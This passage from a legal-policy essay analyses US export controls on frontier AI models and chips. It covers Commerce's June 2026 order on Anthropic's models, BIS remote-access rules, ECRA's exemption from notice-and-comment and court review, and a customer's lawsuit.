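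Section 4817(b)(1) requires no military link and does not confine Commerce to a list of countries, though Commerce must consider existing country restrictions and likely end users when it decides how strict to be. The section applies only to technologies identified through a formal process. Because each ground makes up for limits in the other, Lutnick may have cited both for that reason. This may also be why an order that affected all foreigners came with a reason about military spies.

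### Does Commerce have to identify a technology first?

Section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code directs Commerce to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out the joint agency process with its comment period. It also allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that they need a license. An export control expert whom Reuters consulted said Commerce had never used this power before.

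Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Lutnick wrote, so nobody could have commented on it. Commerce might have relied on an earlier identification of some wider category. BIS listed AI in its 2018 request for ideas but had not chosen any technology at that point.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, raised the problem in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the required process and, if not, on what basis it claimed authority to bypass it. They mistakenly cited a paragraph about how strict a control should be. The process they meant is in subsection (a)(2). They also asked for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding and whether other companies' models had the same capability.

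The word "identified" suggests that a technology has to be identified before Commerce can impose an interim control on it. The statute also presents interim controls as an alternative to "publishing additional regulations", so it makes more sense to read "interim" as the period between identifying a technology and publishing a permanent rule. Commerce could reply that an interim control is useless if it has to wait months for comments, and that Congress must have meant it for emergencies, but that reading fits the statute's wording less well.

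A more modest defense is that agencies might be able to identify a technology quickly, impose an interim control and take comments later. Congress called the process "regular" and "ongoing", let it draw on classified information, and required it to "include" a comment period without saying when. Agencies would still have to make some kind of identification, and Commerce has not publicly pointed to one. An Anthropic customer sued over the letter on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

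### Is access to a model an export?

Both legal grounds also require an export, reexport or transfer. A Fable 5 user types a request and receives an answer. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, stay on the company's servers.

Commerce's theory was that access counts as a "release" of technology. Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay gives two reasons to doubt the theory: users never see the model's weights, design or code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown separately objects that the Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and that Lutnick did not name one.

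Commerce could point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software: the EAR don't treat sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. The analogy is reasonable, though distillation may be a much cheaper way to copy something valuable. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they help someone develop a controlled item, but Lutnick put the license requirement on the models themselves.

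The EAR did contain one entry written for AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS did not remove it until November 2026. Using it would have meant reviving part of a rule that the administration had publicly denounced. It also might not have helped, since Anthropic was giving customers access to the models without handing over the weights.

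The law shaped both the form of the order and the reason given for it. If the danger was that a model with its safeguards bypassed could help people break into computers, an American criminal was as much a concern as a foreign one. Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners because export law applies only to them, and it worked as a general recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. When he relaxed it, he wrote about safeguards and cooperation, which fits a concern about misuse in general at least as well as one about foreign spies. But the letter is weak evidence that the law keeps forecasts out of the government's stated reasons. The known dispute was over what two existing models could do that month, and nobody has shown that a prediction about later AI was behind it.

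### How the November 2026 rule handles remote access

Five months later Commerce dealt with remote access again, this time for chips. Section 744.24 of the EAR, the new control on data centers that serve companies from D:5 countries, requires a license to ship the chips. BIS doesn't have to argue that renting out computing power is an export, because the rental matters only as a use of the exported chips.

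The same approach works for many chips that are already abroad. Under the EAR, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and a year later rents most of them to a company based in Shenzhen. That change is a transfer, so the data center needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who took no part in the original sale. BIS also adds up the computing power of data centers linked to work as a single system, so the customer can't stay under the threshold by spreading its work across them.

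The argument is weaker for data centers that were already serving such customers when BIS published the rule, because no chip is crossing a border and nobody is changing how the chips are used. BIS gave these data centers 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns chips they may want to buy later, which BIS clearly has the power to withhold. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable".

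It is unclear whether BIS could have controlled remote access directly. Congress gave it power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, and a customer who rents computing power receives no item. BIS had long taken this view of cloud services, and its advisory opinions saying so were still on its website in June 2026. Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, reads the November rule as narrowing that position without completely overturning it.

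Mayer Brown takes the Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress in June 2026 that would give BIS explicit power over remote access, as further evidence that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because members of Congress often propose bills just to remove doubt, and a bill that hasn't passed can't change what the Export Control Reform Act means.

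Regulating shipments seems to leave a gap. A data center in Virginia can buy American chips without anyone exporting them, and an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia therefore appears to fall outside section 744.24, although it could train the same models there as in Malaysia. BIS describes the control as applying to "overseas data centers". It is hard to think of a security reason for this difference, but it follows from using a law about exports.

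In this case the law affected the form of the control but did not require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to name a military or weapons use, because BIS was using its general power over items. BIS still justified the rule by citing what advanced AI could do for foreign militaries and intelligence services. It also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers use, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". Officials were not legally required to give those reasons, so a required military link can't be the only source of the military language in chip controls.

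## How does the rulemaking procedure affect what gets explained?

BIS's rulemaking procedure might help explain why it gives military reasons even when the statute doesn't require them. Most federal agencies have to publish a draft rule, disclose the evidence behind it and respond to objections. BIS can skip all of this for a chip control, so officials who want the control because of a forecast about AI don't have to publish or defend the forecast. But other people in the government still read the draft preamble, and they may be more comfortable with some reasons than with others.

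### The October 2022 rule from draft to publication

ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, calls BIS's Regulatory Policy team "the people who write the BIS regulations". Officials elsewhere, particularly at State, Defense and Energy, normally review the team's drafts too. The preamble mentions "extensive United States government consideration" but doesn't describe who took part or what they disagreed about.

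BIS put the finished rule on public display on October 7, 2022. The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect that day, those on US persons on October 12, and those on advanced chips on October 21. BIS held its public briefing on October 13, six days after the first controls took effect.

BIS first asked for comments by December 12, but according to the docket, the comment period ran to February 1, 2023, and drew 49 comments. BIS replied in October 2023 with two more interim final rules, its revised chip rule and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In spring 2024, it issued corrections and asked for comments on those. An exporter who objected to the original reasoning in October 2022 therefore waited a year for a reply and had to obey the rule in the meantime.

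### The exemption and its 1979 predecessor

BIS can work this way because section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code exempts "functions exercised" under ECRA from the APA's sections on rulemaking and court review. It also exempts them from the APA's rules on formal hearings, except in certain penalty cases.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 had almost the same exemption (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, 2000). But in the next subsection Congress said it wanted new controls published "in proposed form with meaningful opportunity for public comment" before they took effect, "to the extent practicable". If officials had to act at once, Congress wanted them to take comments afterward and reissue the rule in final form after fully considering those comments.

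Section 4821 omits the 1979 Act's statement that Congress intended export control rules to be proposed for public comment when practicable. The legal loss was probably small, because the statement wasn't a firm command and the same section of the 1979 Act blocked the ordinary lawsuit that might have enforced it. Officials could also have argued that a proposal wasn't practicable in 2022, because Chinese buyers would have stocked up on chips during the comment period. But critics lost a standard they could hold the agency to.

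BIS's practice since 2022 looks much like the fallback in the 1979 Act, except that BIS has tended to replace one interim rule with another. The H200 rule of January 2026 is further from that fallback because BIS didn't ask for comments. The 1979 wording might not have covered the H200 rule anyway, since it applied to regulations "imposing controls" and this rule relaxed one.

ECRA does require a comment period in section 4817, which sets the process for emerging technologies. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security considered using that process for chipmaking equipment, which would have brought comments first. It rejected the option in the rule's preamble, citing the "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions".

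An agency concerned with national security can propose a rule before imposing it. In October 2026, a month before the remote access rule, the Treasury Department's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act* announced proposed changes to the government's program on American investment abroad. Treasury already had a program in force, so it had less to lose by waiting. BIS's July 2024 proposal on military-support end users had still not changed the general prohibitions on US persons two years later, and such delays give officials in a hurry a reason not to propose a rule first.

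### What notice and comment would require

Under the APA, an agency's duties come partly from the statute and partly from decades of court decisions about what counts as a fair chance to comment.

| Matter | Ordinary rule under the APA | Chip rule under ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agency publishes it before making a final decision | BIS can go straight to a binding rule |
| Evidence | The agency discloses the main studies and data it relied on | No APA duty to disclose any |
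| Objections | The agency answers significant comments | BIS decides which to answer, if any |
| Reasons | The agency states the rule's basis and purpose | No APA duty, though the *Federal Register*'s publishing rules still call for a preamble |
| Waiting period | Normally 30 days before the rule takes effect | None |
| Small businesses | The agency analyzes the effects, unless it certifies that they are minor | No analysis |
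| Courts | Ordinary review of the reasoning | Barred, though a few kinds of claim survive |

Under ECRA, nobody can make BIS show the source of a forecast it relies on or answer objections before a control takes effect. If BIS had been required to follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure, and had relied openly on a forecast that AI may automate AI research within five years, it would have had to show where the forecast came from. Nvidia could have replied that the date was too early, or that Chinese laboratories would automate AI research anyway using chips made in China. BIS would then have had to answer in writing before the control took effect.

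The ordinary notice-and-comment procedure might not have brought the forecast into the open. BIS could have based the rule on military uses it could document and left out the forecast, and a cautious lawyer might well have recommended that. Notice and comment makes an agency defend the reasons it gives, but it is much worse at uncovering reasons the agency leaves out, because commenters can only guess at them. The exemption may even make it easier to publish a bold forecast, since BIS would not have to produce evidence for it or reply to every company that doubted it.

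The Paperwork Reduction Act still applied to the October 2022 rule, so BIS estimated that the rule would bring 1,700 more license applications a year, each taking 29.4 minutes to complete. BIS had no similar duty to estimate how much the controls would slow China's military or cost American chip companies. It also prepared no analysis of the effects on small businesses, because that analysis is legally required only when an agency has to propose a rule first.

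### Comments after publication

Public comments still give BIS some reason to explain itself, but mostly on matters other than the danger it cites to justify the controls. In 2022 it asked commenters whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for advanced chips and how much supply chains depended on a temporary license, but not whether its account of the danger was right.

People who have to comply with a rule have the most reason to comment on it, and they want to know which chips it covers and what records to keep. The Bureau of Industry and Security does respond to them. It issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) in response to public requests for clearer procedures, partly to help chip factories and packaging companies comply. Mondaq's *“Foreign Affairs” Assertion May Impact Public Comment, Timing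 for U.S. Trade Rules* (2025), an analysis by trade lawyers, reports that comments on proposed trade rules have often led to material changes, such as adjusted standards, corrected errors and clearer wording. Changes like these improve the binding text but don't lead the government to explain more of its reasons for the rule.

The timing can also make comments nearly useless as a check. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, comments on the AI Diffusion Rule were due on May 15, 2025, the same day exporters were to start complying with most of it. By then a new administration had taken over. It decided not to enforce the rule, a decision Morrison Foerster connects with protests from industry and foreign partners. The critics seem to have helped defeat the rule through political pressure, and BIS never had to answer them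 in a preamble.

### What Congress receives

Under section 4821(c), the President must notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR, "with an explanation of the intent and rationale". This is the closest ECRA's section on procedure comes to requiring the government to give reasons.

The duty to explain a change to the congressional committees is light. Congress did not specify how detailed the explanation must be, how far in advance it must arrive or whether the public may see it, and the committees don't have to approve the change. An official could meet the requirement by sending a summary of the preamble.

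Still, the report could contain more than the preamble. Legislators can ask follow-up questions and hear classified answers, so officials might describe a forecast to them that they would never print in the *Federal Register*. If a forecast is missing from a preamble, that doesn't show that the administration hid it from Congress.

### Clearance and reused wording

Several departments may have to accept a draft before BIS can publish it. Defense officials can readily confirm that computers help with radar and missile design. A claim that AI will overtake human researchers by a certain year is harder to clear, because reviewers who all support the control may disagree about the date or think it reckless for the government to commit to one. The easiest solution is to delete the claim. This account is plausible, but it is based on how committees generally work, not on any published draft of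 a chip rule.

Formal White House review of chip rules has varied. Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to send "significant" rules to the President's budget office for review. BIS treated the H200 rule as significant, but it claimed in 2022 that its first chip rule fell outside the order. White House staff can also shape a rule outside this review, as the National Security Council did in November 2026.

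The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reused old wording to explain its chip controls. In October 2022 it wrote that China was using advanced systems to improve the speed and accuracy of military "decision making, planning, and logistics", and for cognitive electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Its spring 2024 press release on the corrections rule listed the same uses in nearly the same order, although ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and the public idea of what AI could do had changed a good deal.

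However, BIS wrote in 2022 that China was already using these systems for such purposes, while in 2024 it made the weaker claim that AI applications "can be leveraged" for them. Drafters who reuse approved language don't have to make the whole argument again, so the reasons officials gave in the first rule can easily stay in later rules after the thinking behind them has changed.

### Whose reasons did BIS publish in November 2026?

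The remote access rule describes Commerce as establishing the new restrictions and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as imposing them. In its press release, however, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule.

Agencies often publish rules that the White House wanted, but they rarely announce that somebody else wrote them. The statement came during a public quarrel. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a blowup with China.

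The credit line might therefore simply describe who drafted the rule. It might also be meant to assign credit, or to distance Commerce from a rule that could irritate Beijing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly beforehand that Commerce was finishing the rule, and that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Commerce may have finished a text that others had mostly written.

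The scandal over Megaspeed probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal, which also involved Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before and has since returned. But The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported in August that a small group in the administration was working on such a rule. Officials wanted the control before the scandal, though the scandal may have given them a reason to hurry. In its press release, BIS explains the rule as closing a route around existing restrictions and does not mention Megaspeed.

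If the credit line is accurate, it is also evidence against attributing the military language to habits that the usual drafters at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formed over decades of export control. In a text credited to the Treasury and the National Security Council, BIS still warned of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and cyber-espionage, along with less traditional dangers such as "algorithmic theft". The drafters may have copied earlier preambles, or BIS staff may have edited the draft. If neither happened, the vocabulary is common to security officials well beyond BIS. Either way, a speech by a Commerce official is weak evidence of why the government wanted this rule.

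### The March 2025 notice on foreign affairs

The APA has its own exception to the rulemaking requirements, for a "military or foreign affairs function" of the United States. The State Department (2025) tried to broaden this exception greatly in a notice published on March 14, 2025. In it, Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that "all efforts, conducted by any agency of the federal government" to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across US borders count as foreign affairs functions.

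The notice removing trade from Administrative Procedure Act (APA) review changed little for chip controls. Congress had already exempted rules under ECRA in 2018, as a former official told Export Compliance Daily in *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*. In October 2022, BIS had also claimed the foreign affairs exception as an independent second ground for exemption. The former official thought the notice might matter more for another BIS office, which restricts imports of Chinese connected vehicles and drones under emergency powers that have no such exemption.

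Rubio's view may not bind anyone outside the executive branch. Lawyers told the same publication that courts will decide what counts as a foreign affairs function, and one doubted that a judge would give Rubio's opinion much weight. The determination cites only the APA's sections on rulemaking and hearings, while ECRA's exemption also covers court review. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the H200 rule ten months later, it cited only ECRA, not the foreign affairs exception, as its basis for skipping notice and comment.

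### Does the procedure favor military reasons?

The rulemaking procedure may slightly affect what BIS explains. In October 2022 BIS said its rule involved a military or foreign affairs function, both to claim the APA exception and to stay outside Executive Order 12866. The order's exclusion does not extend to rules on exports of "non-defense articles". BIS can more easily argue that the exclusion covers a chip rule if the rule spends several pages on missiles and electronic warfare rather than on automated research. But BIS did not need the APA exception, and the order is an internal instruction that outsiders can't enforce in court.

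BIS made neither claim in the H200 rule, and it justified the policy by citing technological superiority and leadership in AI rather than military uses. This is consistent with the idea that claiming a military function encourages military reasons, but there is a simpler explanation. BIS was making it easier to sell chips to China, and a warning about the Chinese military would have been an odd argument for that.

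The need to show urgency could also lead BIS to emphasize present dangers over future ones. BIS justified the speed of the October 2022 rule by "immediate concerns" about China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to misuse the items. A danger expected in five years can justify a control, but it is a weaker reason for not waiting 60 days for comments than something an army is already doing. Here too, BIS didn't have to give this justification, because ECRA's exemption from the comment requirement doesn't depend on urgency.

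The chip rules suggest that the procedure mostly permits thin explanations without dictating their content. BIS issued all the rules under the same exemption, so the exemption can't account for how much their explanations differ. In 2022, BIS described particular weapons, reviewed earlier actions against Chinese supercomputer centers and quoted an intelligence assessment. In the H200 rule, it gave its general case for the policy in a couple of sentences.

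The rulemaking procedure did not keep forecasts out of BIS's explanations. The assessment that BIS quoted in 2022 predicted that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and BIS did not have to defend that forecast to anyone. Using it in a preamble carried little risk because it concerned warheads and the intelligence agencies had already published it. A forecast about AI might have met more resistance during clearance, but only the drafts and the reviewers' comments could show that, and agencies normally withhold both.

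## Do lawsuits give agencies a reason to word their explanations cautiously?

BIS doesn't have to defend a chip rule to the public before the rule takes effect. It might have to defend the rule to a judge afterward, but Congress has closed off most of the lawsuits that would test a hard-to-prove claim, such as a forecast about AI. Lawsuits may therefore give BIS's lawyers little reason to word a chip rule as cautiously as an ordinary regulation. In most other areas of regulation, government lawyers have good reason to prefer claims they can prove in court.

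### What courts usually do with an agency's reasons

Under *SEC v. Chenery*, courts normally judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on stock they bought while the company was reorganizing, and it justified the order with principles from earlier court decisions. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those decisions didn't support the order, and it refused to consider other grounds that the Commission's lawyers raised later. The Commission then reached the same result with a better explanation, which the Court accepted in 1947.

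Courts also judge whether an agency's reasons are adequate. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), regulators had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts and then dropped the requirement. Most carmakers planned to use automatic belts that drivers could detach, so the regulators doubted that the requirement would save many lives. The Court found this explanation inadequate, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency can also lose under *State Farm* if its explanation contradicts its own evidence.

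The third case involved the Commerce Department itself. Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that Commerce staff had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the explanation as contrived. The administration, which was running out of time to print the forms, dropped the question.

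According to the usual theory of cautious drafting, which follows from these cases, an agency's lawyers recommend deleting claims that the other side could find experts to dispute. They would keep "China's military uses advanced computers to design missiles," which they can support with a document, but recommend deleting "AI will automate AI research within five years."

The theory fits *State Farm* much better than the other two cases. Under *Chenery*, an agency that leaves out a forecast can't rely on it later if its military evidence turns out to be thin, so it has a reason to publish every important ground. Under the census case, an agency can lose in court for hiding its real reason, although the Court also accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one. So an official who really worried about Chinese missiles and also expected AI to transform research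 could publish only the first concern without it being a pretext.

Courts sometimes apply this kind of review to national security decisions. In March 2021 a federal judge blocked the Defense Department from designating the phone maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company. The department had relied partly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award the Chinese state had given its founder. The judge found that this was far too little evidence, and lawyers who work on China policy would have good reason to remember the case.

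### A spinning mill on the Entity List

None of this applies directly to chip rules, because ECRA exempts them from court review under the APA. A chipmaker can't sue on the ground that a rule is badly reasoned. It can argue that BIS went beyond the power Congress gave it (an ultra vires claim), but such claims are hard to win, as *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows. That case was decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many of the challenges to agencies in Washington.

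Changji operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, a Chinese region where the US government says factories use the forced labor of Uyghurs and other minorities. In July 2020 Commerce added Changji and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List for their part in human rights abuses. Changji denied using forced labor, sued, and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have protected it while the case continued.

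Its main argument was respectable. Section 4813(a)(2), which creates the Entity List, refers only to the dangerous uses in section 4811(2)(A), not to human rights, which come under section 4811(2)(D). When Congress names some grounds for a power, courts often infer that it meant to exclude others.

But under the court's test, a plaintiff with an ultra vires claim has to show three things:

- Congress ruled out court review only by implication, without saying so expressly.
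- The plaintiff has no other way to get a court to hear the claim.
- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

The court decided the case on the last requirement. The model for that requirement is *Leedom v. Kyne*, a 1958 Supreme Court case about a labor board. Congress had barred the board from putting professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it, but the board combined them without a vote. An agency's mistake has to be about that blatant to meet the requirement.

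In Changji's case, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the court, found that ECRA lets Commerce list companies for violating human rights. Section 4813(a)(16) allows Commerce to take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out ECRA, provided the law doesn't otherwise prohibit it. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's purposes, and Congress didn't forbid such listings. Changji's own lawyers had conceded that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers. The court called the inference that Congress meant to exclude grounds it didn't name "a feeble helper" even in ordinary cases about agencies. It also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security.

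The court's answer to Changji's second argument matters more for preambles. Changji argued that BIS had given none of the "specific and articulable facts" that BIS's own regulation requires before it lists a company. The court doubted that breaking a regulation could ever make an action ultra vires. Even if it could, the court saw "no occasion to flyspeck" BIS's findings or explanation, because that would largely recreate the *State Farm* review that Congress had barred.

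This removes most of the legal reason for cautious wording. If BIS had written in a chip rule that AI would probably outperform human researchers by 2030, and Nvidia had sued with ten experts who thought the date was absurd, the court wouldn't have weighed their evidence, because a forecast counts as one of the agency's facts. A well-documented claim about missiles wouldn't have made BIS any safer, since the court wouldn't have checked that either.

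BIS changed its wording after the case, even though it had won. In March 2023 it amended the Entity List regulation to confirm that protecting human rights anywhere in the world is a foreign policy interest it considers. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's client note *BIS Amends EAR to Explicitly Include Protection of Human Rights* (2023), BIS said the change was consistent with clause (2)(D) and with the court's decision. Lawsuits can therefore affect what BIS writes, but this one led BIS to state its actual reason more openly and tie it to a clause of the statute, rather than substitute a military reason. An official whose reason was a forecast about AI could also have stated it openly and tied it to the paragraph on technological leadership.

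### How the Supreme Court narrowed the exception

The Supreme Court made ultra vires claims harder still in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a private site in West Texas to store used nuclear fuel. Texas and a local business, Fasken, objected that no law allowed the Commission to license storage there. They couldn't use the ordinary route to court because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding, so they also claimed that the Commission had acted ultra vires.

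The Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Texas and Fasken had presented "a typical statutory-authority argument" as an ultra vires claim. An ultra vires claim succeeds only if an agency acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition, so misreading the law is not enough. The claim also fails if Congress has provided another adequate way to get judicial review or has ruled out review altogether. Two legal experts thought the decision might limit such claims generally, according to *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025).

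Exporters can probably still bring ultra vires claims, because ECRA rules out only APA review. But they need a specific prohibition, and the statute has few. One is section 4815, which forbids BIS to charge a fee for processing a license application. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue, and in January 2026 he imposed a 25 percent charge on more advanced chips. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare calls this an illegal tax that ECRA expressly prohibits, and argues that companies and states can sue. The government could answer that a tax on sales is not a processing fee.

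BIS could not protect itself from that claim by writing a more careful preamble, because the dispute is about whether the government may take the money. Careful wording also would not protect Commerce from the argument that it had to identify a technology before it sent Anthropic its June 2026 letter. That argument is based on a command in the statute, so it is more likely to succeed than a complaint about reasoning. But the government could reply that Congress told Commerce to follow a process and never specifically prohibited the letter.

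### Constitutional claims and model weights

ECRA doesn't stop anyone from arguing that a control violates the Constitution. Since *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case brought by a fired CIA employee, the Supreme Court has required very clear language from Congress before it treats constitutional claims as barred. When a court hears a constitutional claim, it may examine whether the government's stated reason is its real one.

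In August 2026, US District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in its challenge to the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the 59-page ruling. Lin found that the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it. She saw no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. The government was expected to fight the ruling.

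The Pentagon did not act under ECRA, so the case doesn't show how a court would read that statute. It does suggest that the government's risk in a constitutional case is that the judge won't believe its stated security reason, which is why it lost this one. More cautious wording would hardly have helped, and an agency that publishes its real forecast is less vulnerable to this kind of inquiry than one that conceals it.

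The other likely constitutional claim concerns speech. Computer code can be speech, even though a chip isn't, and export officials have been sued over this before. In the 1990s the EAR required a license to publish certain encryption programs on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, who had written one as a graduate student, challenged the requirement. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that it was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission before they could speak. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

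That claim is harder to make for model weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while training produces billions of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can read. Still, researchers do publish and study weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that the government should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The AI Diffusion Rule did not control weights that were already public, which avoided the strongest free speech cases.

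If courts did treat model weights as speech, government lawyers would have a reason to word a rule's preamble carefully. Restrictions aimed at ideas are generally much harder to defend than other restrictions, so the preamble should describe what a model can do and not suggest that officials dislike what it might say. But a forecast that a model will automate research or find software flaws already describes what the model can do. The First Amendment therefore gives BIS little reason to cite present military uses rather than future capabilities when it controls weights, and no reason to do so when it controls chips.

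### Broad words after *Loper Bright* and the tariff ruling

Courts have become less willing to let agencies decide what broad words in statutes mean since *Loper Bright* ended the deference required by *Chevron*, a 1984 case. But the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA, which doesn't govern review of controls under ECRA. The D.C. Circuit had already held that ultra vires review favors the agency even more than *Chevron* did. *Loper Bright* has probably widened that gap, because it gave companies a better chance against ordinary regulations but left those challenging a chip rule still needing to show a blatant violation.

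*Loper Bright* could have a small effect on wording. As Moloney notes, courts may still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute if it has "remained consistent over time". BIS therefore has some reason to keep describing "national security" as it did before, though it need not repeat old claims about what AI can do. Moloney, a lawyer worried about lawsuits, advises the government to give companies on the Entity List more explanation, including facts and the particular clauses of ECRA that it relies on.

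Moloney also discusses *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a sanctions case. The Treasury had blocked Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, because North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. Although this security reason was well documented, a federal appeals court ruled against the Treasury over the meaning of "property" in the emergency-powers statute. The service ran partly on software that nobody owned or could change, and the court concluded that such software wasn't property.

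The same thing happened on a much larger scale in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. He then imposed tariffs on most imports under a 1977 statute that lets the President "regulate" importation. The Court held that this power doesn't include tariffs, so it didn't need to decide whether the drugs or the deficits were as dangerous as the President said.

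Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, added a broader argument from the major questions doctrine. Under it, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an agency or the President has a highly consequential power. The three justices saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so this part of the opinion lacked majority support.

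Most chip rules look safe under either approach. Congress explicitly told the President to control exports of items, and BIS and its predecessors have required licenses for decades. The Supreme Court's tariff case, by contrast, involved Congress's power to tax and a statute that no earlier President had used for tariffs. A control on access to an AI model is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because Commerce has to stretch the word "export" to cover it and had never done so before June 2026.

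The major questions doctrine may also provide the best current argument for modest wording. The three justices treated the "economic and political significance" of a claimed power as a reason to doubt that Congress had granted it. If BIS wrote that its rule would decide which country controls a technology that will remake the world economy, a challenger could quote the sentence as proof that the question was too big for BIS to decide. A sentence about military modernization would help a challenger less. But this is a weak reason to tone down a forecast, because the argument has only three votes on the Supreme Court and an exporter would still have to get past the limits on ultra vires claims to make it. The doctrine also doesn't explain the wording of rules from before February 2026 very well, because until then it was less clear that it applied to foreign affairs at all.

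### The lawsuit over Anthropic's models

A lawsuit in June 2026 might have tested several of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. The company relied on Anthropic's Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion lost access when Anthropic switched the model off to comply with Commerce's letter. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

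Legion asked the court to cancel the order and grant a preliminary injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint alleged that the government had gone beyond what ECRA, the 1977 emergency-powers statute and the APA allow. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. Legion also disputed the danger, saying that every frontier model could find software flaws.

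Legion's claims varied widely in strength. The APA claim conflicted directly with the exemption. The argument that other models were equally capable was about facts, which a court doesn't review in an ultra vires case. The missing classification mattered less than it might seem, because an is-informed letter can cover items that BIS has never put on its control list. The argument that using a model over the internet isn't an export was stronger, but Legion would still have had to persuade a judge that Commerce's reading was plainly forbidden and not merely wrong.

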